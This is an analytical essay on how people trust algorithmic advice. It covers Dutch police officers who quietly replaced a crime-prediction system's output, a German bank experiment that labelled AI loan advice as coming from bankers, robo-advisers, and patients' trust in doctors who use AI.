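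As curators, the intelligence officers decided for themselves what managers needed to know. They asked their local IT desk for an Excel-based tool to store, label and analyse police reports. It showed patterns in past crimes but did not make predictions. Wendy, another intelligence officer, said that they now spotted a problem first and then checked whether CAS supported their judgement. At management meetings they showed a single slide with advice, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, and gave no source. The managers usually followed the advice and did not notice that the intelligence officers had replaced the predictions.

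### Whether CAS had to be a black box

The intelligence officers gave up on CAS partly because they could not find out why it marked a particular square. One of them, Fred, said the police needed the reason to choose a response. They could send a patrol if CAS marked a square because of past burglaries, but they should warn residents to improve their locks if it marked the square because the residents were wealthy. Wendy said that even the three most important reasons for each prediction would help. The data scientists gave the officers a list of the variables, but said it was hard to tell how the algorithm reached a prediction and that its calculations probably went beyond human reasoning.

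Waardenburg concludes that the algorithm's opacity created a boundary that the intelligence officers could not cross. But a logistic regression is easier to take apart than most machine-learning models. It calculates the probability of a crime as

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Each x is the value of a variable and each b is its weight. Suppose a typical square has a sum of −4, which gives a probability of 1.8 percent. In another square, recent burglaries add 1.5 and high house prices add 0.5, which raises the sum to −2 and the probability to 11.9 percent. Most of the increase comes from recent burglaries, so Fred would suggest a patrol.

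In practice, the reasons would be less clear-cut because many of the variables overlap, such as the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one, and the model may split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Still, it should often be possible to tell whether crime history or neighbourhood characteristics mattered more. The difficulty therefore seems to have been at least partly organisational. The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

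The data scientists also dismissed the intelligence officers' feedback. When an intelligence officer reported that CAS had predicted car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that the place really was a parking area. Employees at Tapestry respected the colleagues who had helped build their model, but the intelligence officers had no such relationship with the people who built CAS.

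### What the patrol officers trusted

Waardenburg and colleagues' central argument is that patrol officers credited the algorithm with recommendations that owed much of their clarity and local detail to intelligence officers. The CAS map could show whole districts covered in hotspots, and some of its predictions made no sense to the intelligence officers. At briefings, however, patrol officers saw only a tidy slide with a place, a time and perhaps a suspect. They came to regard algorithms as more objective than police officers' own knowledge, although the recommendations were largely subjective.

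Some of the interviews fit this argument well. One patrol officer, impressed by the number of variables, said that CAS "must really be a monster". Another, Harry, said that neighbourhood officers were subjective and had their own agendas, while the data might point to a different problem. Neighbourhood officers had once drawn up the to-do lists for patrols, but managers took over this task and relied mainly on the intelligence officers' advice. In effect, the managers replaced the neighbourhood officers' judgement with that of the intelligence officers, which looked like data.

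Other remarks suggest that patrol officers trusted people as well as the algorithm. Harry also said he trusted "the people who really understand this". A colleague trusted the organisation, assuming that the police would not have introduced CAS out of the blue. The commander who defended Louisa's choice of suspect cited the intelligence department and did not mention CAS.

Accepting advice does not always show trust either. When the commander ended the discussion about the suspect, the patrol officers may simply have recognised that arguing was pointless.

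Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting the labelling experiments of Logg and colleagues. Some teams would see a recommendation attributed to CAS, and others the same recommendation attributed to the intelligence department. If both groups followed it equally often, the algorithm's reputation would probably matter little. The study included no such test, so although patrol officers praised algorithms and followed the slides, it cannot establish whether they followed the slides because they trusted algorithms.

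The patrol officers welcomed what they took to be an algorithm's advice, so the term "algorithm aversion" does not describe them. It fits the intelligence officers better, because they came to prefer their own judgement after seeing what looked like errors. But this preference counts as aversion only if CAS was at least as accurate as they were, and nobody knows whether it was.

Automation bias comes closer to describing the patrol officers. Those who objected to the suspect had relevant knowledge but deferred anyway, much like a pilot who follows the computer despite seeing contrary evidence. But Louisa, not CAS, had chosen the suspect. Reminding the officers that algorithms make mistakes would have warned them about CAS, when they needed to question her choice.

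Unlike bank clients whose adviser openly passes on advice from AI, the officers could not tell which parts of a slide came from the algorithm, so it was hard for them to calibrate their trust. When Louisa and Ben chose an unfamiliar hotspot to keep the officers interested, the officers might have blamed CAS if a patrol found nothing there, or credited it if they caught a burglar.

The station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47 percent in a year. Managers attributed the drop largely to the algorithm, although intelligence officers were already deleting and editing its predictions by then.

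The police publicly acknowledged the human role. Website voor de Politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* explains that the police team, not the system, decides where officers go. But a patrol officer can't learn from this general statement who chose the suspect on that morning's slide.

### Whether the changes improved the predictions

Waardenburg did not measure the accuracy of CAS or of the intelligence officers' advice. The fall in burglaries cannot show whether either was accurate, because criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. A station that wins an award for the largest fall in the country has probably also had some luck, such as starting from an unusually bad year.

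The intelligence officers may well have improved some of the predictions. They noticed that CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning and looked for the reason in police reports. Someone who leaves home at 8 a.m. and discovers a break-in at 6 p.m. can only report that it happened within that ten-hour window. The officers concluded that CAS treated such burglaries as if they had happened at 8 a.m. If every moment in the window is equally likely, there is only a 40 percent chance that the burglary happened before noon. The data scientists defended their method as the only scientifically proven one, but the intelligence officers built a weighted average of the time windows into their own tool.

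Other changes are harder to defend. A week without burglaries is weak evidence that the next week will be quiet, especially in a small area where burglaries are rare. Choosing an unfamiliar hotspot could send patrols to a place with less crime, although this might still be worthwhile if officers were more likely to follow the advice to go there. Suppose the risk of a burglary during a shift is 4 percent in a familiar square, where officers follow the advice half the time, and 3 percent in an unfamiliar one, where they follow it 80 percent of the time. Over 1,000 shifts, they would be present for about 20 burglaries in the familiar square or 24 in the unfamiliar one. Nobody measured these rates, so Louisa and Ben could not know whether their choice helped.

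To compare the methods, the police could have kept one weekly list of the squares CAS rated most dangerous and another of the squares the intelligence officers would have chosen. They would have had to send patrols to a randomly chosen half of the squares on each list and judge the predictions by the burglaries in the other half, because a patrol might prevent a burglary and make a good prediction look wrong.

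It is also unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. Waardenburg's detailed observations come from one intelligence department of about 15 people, although intelligence officers from other stations also spoke at national meetings about the need to replace predictions. She notes that the police are unusually hierarchical and value brevity, and that radiologists, for example, might demand much more evidence before accepting advice. The managers she studied checked their phones while the intelligence officers explained their slides. Managers who asked where a recommendation came from could have discovered that the officers had replaced the prediction.

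### The end of CAS

The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. By then CAS used a simpler model, based on the number of crimes in and around a square over the previous 12 weeks and the number of known suspects living nearby. Staff still combined its output with other police information to recommend where to send people.

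The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly abandoned CAS. The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), answered parliament's questions about the article in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*. He wrote that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. It no longer met the police's standards for algorithms, and fixing the problems would have taken more effort than it was worth. Amnesty International had warned that CAS could reinforce existing prejudices. Van Weel said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, and that CAS had stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income and household composition after 2022.

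The minister also told parliament that CAS gave probabilities for areas and never for people, and that police needed further information and a human judgement before they acted. This is consistent with how CAS worked, but in the June 2018 briefing a human judgement added a person to the prediction.

Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) reported in *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the police had used the algorithm for years without evidence that it worked. Crime figures alone could not have shown that it worked at the station Waardenburg studied, because by the end of her fieldwork managers were sending patrols on advice that came mainly from the intelligence officers and their Excel tool.

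## Bank advisers who passed on AI investment advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to the same advice when it is labelled differently, which nobody tested with the Dutch patrol officers. The experiment took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Some customers read that their advice came from an AI system, others that it came from a banker, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with the AI.

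### How the bankers changed the AI's advice

The researchers trained the AI, a neural network, on about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. It used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, to predict whether the borrower would default, and its predictions were correct for 73 percent of the loans in a test set. It also put each loan into one of seven risk classes and recommended investing whenever the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

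In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. For each loan, they chose a risk class and a recommendation, saw the AI's risk class, and then chose again. The researchers hid the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would not simply copy it. For each banker, the researchers randomly picked one recommendation made before the AI's input and one made after, and paid €10 for each correct one.

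The bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation on about 59 percent of loans before they saw the risk class it assigned and on 70 percent afterwards. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could add little because they had only the seven facts that the AI had already used. By contrast, *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Wang and others in which loan evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. The evaluators added most when they noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and used them to decide when to overrule it.

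The bank's customers received advice on ten of the 24 loans. For each loan, the researchers used the bankers' most common answer but told customers that it came from one banker. About 11 bankers had assessed each loan, so the advice was probably less erratic than a single banker's advice would be.

The table shows all ten loans. In the experiment, €100 invested in a loan paid out 100 × (1 + r)^(m/12) euros if the borrower repaid it, where r is the annual interest rate and m the number of months. If the borrower defaulted, the investor got nothing.

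| Purpose and interest rate | Risk class (AI, banker with AI) | AI's advice | Banker-with-AI advice | €100 invested became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, 18.25% | 6, 5 | Don't invest | Don't invest | €231 |
| Credit card debt, 7.26% | 2, 2 | Invest | Invest | €123 |
| Car, 5.32% | 1, 1 | Invest | Invest | €117 |
| Combining debts, 10.99% | 3, 4 | Invest | Invest | €137 |
| Credit card debt, 9.99% | 3, 5 | Invest | Invest | €0 |
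| Credit card debt, 21.99% | 6, 6 | Don't invest | Don't invest | €0 |
| Combining debts, 15.41% | 5, 5 | Don't invest | Don't invest | €0 |
| Renovation, 19.99% | 4, 5 | Invest | Don't invest | €173 |
| Renovation, 15.99% | 5, 4 | Don't invest | Invest | €210 |
| Credit card debt, 7.69% | 2, 5 | Invest | Invest | €125 |

The AI and the bankers were each right about seven loans. The bankers departed from the AI's recommendation on the two renovation loans and were right about one of them.

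### Whether customers followed the advice

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches. The analysis excludes seven who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 130. For each loan, customers decided whether to invest €100 of the researchers' money, read the advice with one of the three labels, and decided again. Twenty customers later received the outcome of one of their decisions, chosen at random.

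The AI's advice differed from the bankers' on six of the loans, in the risk class, the recommendation or both. It was identical on the other four, so only the label could make a difference.

| Decisions that matched the advice on the four shared loans | AI label (45 customers) | Banker-with-AI label (42 customers) |
|---|---|---|
| Before customers saw the advice | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| After customers saw the advice | 68.3% | 79.2% |

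On these loans, advice labeled as AI had no overall effect, but the same advice raised agreement by almost 14 points when a banker was involved.

A regression that adjusts for age, first decisions and other characteristics estimates the effect of the banker's involvement at 15.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 25. This estimate depends almost entirely on the same four loans, although Yang and colleagues present it as coming from all ten. The regression gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so it estimates the label's effect by comparing customers who saw the same advice on the same loan. On the other six loans, those customers all saw the same label, so comparing them provides no information about its effect.

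The advice was correct on all four shared loans, so the field experiment provides good evidence that customers follow correct advice more often when a banker is involved, but almost no evidence about whether they also follow wrong advice more often.

Yang and colleagues also report a larger effect for risky loans (21.3 points) than for less risky ones (9.4 points). The effect for less risky loans was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects could also easily be chance. In addition, both sources warned customers against the two risky loans they shared and recommended the two safer ones, so customers may have responded more to a banker's warning than to a banker's encouragement, whatever the risk.

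### What customers earned

Customers with the banker-with-AI label reportedly earned 44.9 percent more than those with the AI label. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives heavy weight to losing everything. Falling from €100 to nothing lowers the logarithm by 4.6, while rising from €100 to €231 raises it by only 0.8. The estimated effect of 0.371 would arise if 8 in every 100 customers kept their €100 instead of putting it into a loan that defaulted (0.08 × 4.6 ≈ 0.37). That would raise the average payoff by €8 per decision.

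It also rests mainly on the four loans where the advice was right. Across all ten loans and all three labels, the average payoff fell from €115.20 before the advice to €110.80 after it. Following the banker-with-AI advice on every loan would have earned an average of €111.20, and following the AI €107.50. The advice was right seven times out of ten, but the errors were so expensive that this accuracy was worth little. Both sources steered customers away from two loans that defaulted, but also from the business loan that would have more than doubled their money.

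Customers with the banker-with-AI label may still have earned more than those with the AI label, since €110.80 is an average over everyone. Payoffs also varied less after the advice, which a cautious investor might value. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found something similar in an experiment on pension portfolios in which everyone received advice from a language model. The advice changed the amount and type of risk people took but did not detectably improve returns for a given amount of risk.

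Customers also had little at stake. They were investing money they had just been given, and any one decision had less than a 1 percent chance of being paid out. With their own savings, they might have relied more on the banker or read the loan details more carefully. The main comparison involves only 87 customers in two neighbouring towns, so a bank should be cautious about applying the result. In June 2026 *Management Science* published *Commentary by Dr. Hans-Paul Bürkner*, in which the global chair emeritus of the Boston Consulting Group discusses the study.

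### Better advice or a more comforting source

A banker's involvement could persuade people because they think it makes the advice more accurate, or because they feel better about relying on a person. Yang and colleagues take this distinction from a theory of persuasion called the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people assess the substance of a message when they follow the "central route", and respond to cues that carry no information about its quality, such as the appeal of its source, when they follow the "peripheral route". The theory predicts that these cues matter more when a decision is hard.

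The third label helps to separate the two explanations. Customers given this label saw the same advice as those given the banker-with-AI label, but their description did not mention the AI. They followed the advice slightly more, by 5.4 points, though the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 13 points more to 2 points less. If customers valued the combination of human and machine, they should have followed it less, so the combination was probably not the attraction. Customers also did not clearly penalise the banker for using AI, although patients sometimes penalise doctors for it.

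However, the third label does not rule out that customers thought a banker was more accurate than an AI. The descriptions also differed in ways that could have encouraged this belief. The AI description explained neural networks and said that the system had identified 70 percent of defaulters in a test. The banker-with-AI description repeated this and added that the banker could use their expertise to give a more accurate assessment, and that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead customers. A similar promise about the bank's interests might have made the AI description more persuasive too.

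The researchers addressed most of these differences in a 2024 online experiment with 87 German speakers after exclusions. Everyone saw the same advice on all ten loans, with descriptions of similar length, and learned that the adviser was right about 70 percent of the time. The banker's involvement still increased agreement with the advice by 7.1 points (95 percent interval about 1 to 13).

Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how accurate each kind would be. On average, they expected 65 percent accuracy from a banker, 69 percent from an AI and 76 percent from a banker with an AI. Although they expected the pair to be most accurate, accounting for these expectations hardly changed the estimated effect. Because they expected bankers to be less accurate than AI, a high opinion of bankers' forecasts is unlikely to explain the success of the banker label at the bank.

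The online effect is less than half as large as the one in the branches. This difference could be due to chance, but part of the branch effect may have come from the reassuring description, or from the customers' existing relationship with their bank, which the online participants did not have.

The evidence for emotional trust, which rests on feelings such as comfort, is weaker than the evidence against superior accuracy. Participants rated how comfortable and content they felt about relying on their adviser. The banker's involvement increased emotional trust among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more. There was no such effect among participants who had been confident.

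Averaged over all participants, though, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust by 0.31 points on the rating scale and cognitive trust by 0.34, and neither increase was statistically significant. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the banker's effect on decisions from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so emotional trust explains about a sixth of that effect. Answers to the cognitive trust questions were not very consistent with one another, which makes any role cognitive trust played harder to detect. Participants gave all these ratings after making their final decisions, which may have influenced the ratings.

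It clearly took little human involvement. Unlike Duke's doctors, the customers never spoke to the person who passed on the advice and only read a paragraph of text.

### How a human label can do harm

Customers in this experiment followed the AI's investment advice more when a banker passed it on, even though the researchers found no evidence that the bankers made it more accurate.

Three of the ten banker-with-AI recommendations were wrong. Following them cost €131 on the business loan, €100 on the credit card loan that defaulted and €73 on one of the renovation loans. If the banker's involvement had raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points on every loan, an average customer would have gained about €64 over the ten loans from following more of the right advice and lost about €47 from following more of the wrong advice. The net gain of €17 is less than 2 percent of the €1,000 at stake.

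With worse advice, the same persuasion would cost customers money, and feeling comfortable with the adviser wouldn't help them tell that the advice was worse. Suppose a customer and an adviser disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, so that one of them is right each time, and the banker's name makes the customer give way 20 more times. If the adviser is right in 70 percent of those 20 cases, the customer corrects 14 mistakes and makes 6 new ones. If the adviser is right in only 40 percent, the customer corrects 8 and makes 12.

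Yang and colleagues warn of this and advise firms to keep checking the quality of the combined advice. But a bank has a reason not to check closely, because a banker who approves everything the AI produces costs less than one who examines it, and the label would be just as persuasive. The appearance of a person may even be enough. In an experiment with more than 11,000 truck drivers, which the special issue's introduction attributes to Xu and others, drivers engaged less with a voice chatbot when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. Giving it interjections and filler words reduced the drop in engagement.

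The bank's third label reversed what happened in the Dutch police station, presenting advice that an algorithm had influenced as a banker's own.

### Experiments that found no need for a human

*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reports two preregistered studies that tested whether adding a human would make people less likely to discount an algorithm's advice. Participants received identical advice with different labels, along with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. Based on the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, this feedback should have turned participants against the algorithm. Instead, they gave the advice more weight when they believed that an algorithm had at least partly produced it. Advice attributed to a human and an algorithm together got no more weight than advice attributed to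 an algorithm alone, however the researchers described the combination.

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from human experts, algorithms and the two combined in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*. Like participants in the online bank experiment, their participants expected the combination to be the most accurate, but they did not use its advice more. Telling people how accurate a source was increased their use of its advice, whether it came from experts, algorithms or both, and they used the more accurate sources more.

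In both bodies of work, people's higher expectations of a combined source were not enough to make them follow it. The findings differ on whether a human adds anything else, which may be because the tasks differed. Darrah and Cillo both used the judge–advisor system, which lets people move part of the way towards the advice. The bank's customers faced an all-or-nothing choice, which can magnify a slight preference, and they already knew the bank. These explanations are untested, and the online result is modest enough that a repeat of the study might find no effect.

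Other results show that human involvement can increase or reduce trust, depending on what people fear. The special issue's introduction describes an experiment by Greiner and others in which participants estimated Airbnb prices. Participants used an algorithm's advice more when it was described as incorporating human expertise, especially when their pay did not depend on accuracy. People may rely on what they are told about the source when they have little reason to study the advice itself.

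In a simulated financial market studied by Kormylo and others, people rejected advice from human experts who might betray them, but not from algorithms that carried the same financial risk. Rejecting the experts' advice reduced their earnings by 20 percent. The promise about commission in the bank's description therefore looks more important. Customers who suspect that a banker earns more by selling certain loans may prefer the machine, so a bank that relies on its bankers' names has to give customers reason to believe those bankers are honest.

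### Human advisers in automated investment services

Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, choose a portfolio for each client and adjust it over time. Hybrid services also let the client talk to a human adviser. Data from these services cover clients' own savings over long periods, which the bank experiment could not do.

Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, studied people who had managed their own investments before joining a large American hybrid service. After joining, these investors shifted from individual stocks and actively managed funds towards low-cost index funds, and stopped favouring companies from their own country. Their returns improved relative to the risk they took, mainly because the risk fell. Helping a hesitant client accept such a portfolio is therefore probably good for the client. But the study compares the whole service with managing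 alone, so it cannot show what the human advisers contributed.

Investors can also benefit from automated advice without a human adviser. In a study by Bianchi and Brière, which the special issue's introduction also summarises, a robo-adviser alerted investors when their portfolios had drifted too far from a target and recommended a correction. Investors who used it corrected their portfolios more often and earned higher returns. They could reject any recommendation, yet did almost as well as they would have under full automation.

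The closest test of the human adviser's role is Ansgar Walther's *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*. It uses data from a hybrid service that managed portfolios automatically but randomly matched clients with human advisers, some of whom gave more support than others. Random matching matters because clients who choose an attentive adviser may differ from those who don't. The paper's economic model divides aversion into three parts: continuing discomfort with dealing with an algorithm, pessimism about its ability, and uncertainty about its performance. Human contact can reduce all three, but discomfort was the main one.

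This supports Yang and colleagues' view that people want reassurance more than a better forecast. Clients who only doubt the algorithm should need the adviser less as good results come in, but those who dislike dealing with a machine may need the adviser for as long as they stay. The division between doubt and discomfort depends on the model's assumptions. Nobody observed discomfort directly, and another lasting source of dissatisfaction might look the same in the data.

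Investors say human advice brings higher returns. In Vanguard's *Quantifying the investor’s view on the value of human and robo-advice* (2022), a survey of more than 1,500 American investors, people thought human advice added 5 percent to their annual performance and digital advice 3 percent. More than 90 percent of those with a human adviser would not consider switching to a digital service. Vanguard sells a hybrid service, so it has an interest in these answers, which are beliefs about returns rather than measurements. Investors who like talking to their adviser may also find it easier to justify the fee by pointing to performance than to admit they are paying for companionship.

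## Patients' trust in doctors who consult AI

The bank's customers followed AI-assisted advice more often when a banker passed it on. Whether a doctor can make patients more likely to follow a medical AI's advice depends on what patients compare the doctor with. Most people prefer a doctor who uses AI to an AI working alone, but many also prefer a doctor who doesn't use AI to one who does. A survey can therefore find that patients welcome AI-assisted medicine or that they distrust it, depending on which comparison it uses.

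### A doctor with AI or an AI alone

*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) cites a survey in which 94 percent of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, but only 41 percent would accept screening by AI alone. In another survey, on neurosurgery, the figures were 48 and 18 percent.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why people resist AI that provides care without a doctor. Across ten experiments, they described the same care as coming from either a person or a computer. Participants were less likely to use the computer, and would pay more to switch from a computer to a person than from a person to a computer.

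In one experiment, people chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81, 84 or 87 percent) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a provider's appeal. Being a machine lowered a provider's appeal by 29.8 points on average, but the effect varied between people, with a standard deviation of 52.2 points. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 28 percent of people would have preferred a machine to a person with the same accuracy and price.

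In three further experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or an AI. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 meant they preferred the second provider. The table shows their average answers when the second provider was an AI with the better record.

| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
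| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Longoni and colleagues wrote that participants resisted AI even when it outperformed people. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that all six averages are above 4, so participants preferred the AI whenever it was better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that being an AI counts against a provider and that accuracy or price can outweigh this, not that people always reject AI. Both readings fit the data, because participants preferred a better AI to a worse human, but less strongly than they preferred a human who was better by the same amount.

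Longoni and colleagues explain the resistance by "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants judged care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human provider who made the decision.

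That last result is encouraging for hospitals, because it implies that people were as willing to accept care from a doctor with AI as from a doctor alone. But Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that a doctor's involvement did not help the AI at all. They showed 2,280 people written answers to four medical questions, on topics such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a doctor, to an AI, or to an AI and a doctor together. (ChatGPT had in fact drafted every answer and a doctor had edited it, so only the third label was true.)

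In the first of the two experiments, people rated answers labeled as coming from a doctor 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than those labeled as coming from an AI, and 0.29 more reliable than those labeled as coming from both. The gaps in empathy ratings were almost the same size. The label had no effect on how easy people found the answers to understand. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label than advice labeled as a doctor's, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

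The human had a different role in each experiment. In the experiment by Longoni and colleagues, a person decided with help from the AI. Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised, and people may see that doctor as an editor. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a human with AI more when assured that humans would make the final decision. This supports the explanation that the human's role affected trust, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

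Uniqueness neglect cannot fully explain the later study's results. Its participants judged answers to other people's questions, where according to Longoni and colleagues they should not have minded AI. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, offer a second explanation, which is that people find algorithms hard to understand but wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide.

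### A doctor with AI or a doctor alone

Long before ChatGPT, patients thought less of doctors who used computers to help with diagnosis. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) asked students to imagine that they had a possible ankle fracture or blood clot and to read about a visit to the doctor. The doctor used no diagnostic aid, an unspecified one, or one from a prestigious medical centre. The researchers repeated the ankle experiment with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. The students and the patients both thought the doctor who used no aid was the best at diagnosis.

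A fourth experiment, with 131 medical students, included doctors who followed the computer's recommendation and doctors who overruled it. The students also rated the doctor without an aid highest, above even the doctors who overruled the computer. This suggests that they did not object only to doctors who do what a computer recommends.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) found the same preference among 1,276 American adults. Each participant saw an advert for a family doctor and then rated the doctor from 1 to 5. Some adverts did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

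| What the advert said about AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Used for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Used for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating, but not by much. The largest effect was a drop of 0.41 standard deviations in willingness to book with a doctor who used AI in treatment. With an effect of that size, a person who saw the advert that didn't mention AI would be more willing to book than a person who saw the advert for that doctor about 61 percent of the time.

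The reduction in willingness to book was nearly two-thirds as large when AI was used for administration as when it was used for diagnosis, although administrative use is much less likely to cause a misdiagnosis. Some participants may have disliked the advert more than the AI. A doctor who boasts about software in an advert may seem impersonal whatever the software does. No group saw an advert praising another technology, which would have helped test this explanation.

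Chen and Cui found a larger effect. They described a "Doctor M" with average experience to 1,762 Americans and measured their intention to seek the doctor's help on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the five-point questionnaire equals 0.25. The average was 0.63 when the description said that the doctor did not use AI, 0.50 when it did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" moderately, and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively.

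The main analysis combines the group that read nothing about AI with the group told explicitly that AI wasn't used, so the gap of about 0.25 includes the benefit of ruling AI out. Compared only with the group that read nothing about AI, the penalty is about 0.18. Naming ChatGPT probably made the penalty larger. A patient could reasonably object to a doctor who consults a general chatbot but accept one who uses software built and tested for reading scans.

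### How a doctor can both lend and lose trust

A doctor's involvement can raise patients' trust in an AI diagnosis even if using AI lowers their trust in the doctor. Suppose patients would give a diagnosis 3 out of 5 for trust if it came from an AI alone, 3.8 from a doctor with AI and 4.2 from a doctor alone. Trust in the doctor with AI is then 0.8 points higher than in the AI alone and 0.4 points lower than in the doctor alone. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, cite one earlier study that found this order, though they describe the evidence on doctors with AI as mixed.

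Doctors who consult AI probably gain trust because they can notice what is unusual about a patient and take responsibility for the decision, which reassures people who would not trust a machine. But they probably also lose trust, because asking a machine for help may suggest that they need it. By contrast, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, cite research in which asking other people for advice sometimes made a person seem more competent.

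Patients who avoid AI-assisted doctors may get worse care, since AI advice often makes doctors more accurate. But they have some reason to be suspicious, because doctors sometimes give up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

In experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, members of the public in Germany each imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, the doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. In their comments, many participants worried that doctors would rely on the AI too much, and several wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

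The researchers tested that idea on another 570 people. Their model gives these averages for trust in the doctor's decisions.

| When the doctor looks at the AI's output | AI highlights features | AI suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the images | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| After making an independent assessment | 5.54 | 5.36 |

Deciding first reduced the gap between the two kinds of AI from 0.64 points to 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Participants averaged about 25 years old, so the result may not hold for older patients, who account for most cases of the eye diseases in question. The order that reassures patients may also not produce the best diagnosis. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well as those who decided first.

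Kim and colleagues found that an AI can improve an expert's reputation. They asked 166 people to imagine being the patient in a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The technician worked from reference material, asked an AI for help, or worked while an AI monitored the scan and stepped in if something went wrong. Participants rated the technician's expertise highest when the AI monitored the scan. They may have seen monitoring as a safety check and a request for help as a sign of doubt.

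Only about 28 people watched each of the six versions of the video, and a technician who takes a scan does not make the diagnosis. Viewers rated the technician lower when the technician made a mistake, even though the AI's guidance led to a satisfactory scan.

### Whether to tell patients

Patients usually don't see the AI, so they know about it only if someone tells them. Schaffernak and colleagues note that patients expect to be told when AI has contributed to a decision, and that ethical and legal frameworks increasingly call for this disclosure. Patients who know can ask how the doctor checked the AI's suggestion, or seek a second opinion. If they trust the doctor only because they don't know about the AI, their trust is not calibrated to the care they receive.

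The argument against telling patients that their doctor consulted AI is that they may then reject good advice. Suppose AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 75 to 85 percent, and 80 percent of patients follow their doctor's advice. Out of 1,000 patients, 680 would receive and follow correct advice, compared with 600 without AI. If disclosure cut the share who follow advice to 70 percent, the number would drop to 595, slightly fewer than without AI.

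Disclosure may have a smaller effect, or none, on what patients do. In the first German experiment, the kind of AI did not significantly affect people's willingness to follow the advice. In the second, willingness was about half a point lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had decided on one.

Doctors also have a personal reason to keep quiet about using AI. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) preferred not to tell patients about an AI tool because doing so might advertise that the physician was "no better than the computer I sit in front of". People in other professions have a similar reason not to disclose. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less because using it seemed less legitimate.

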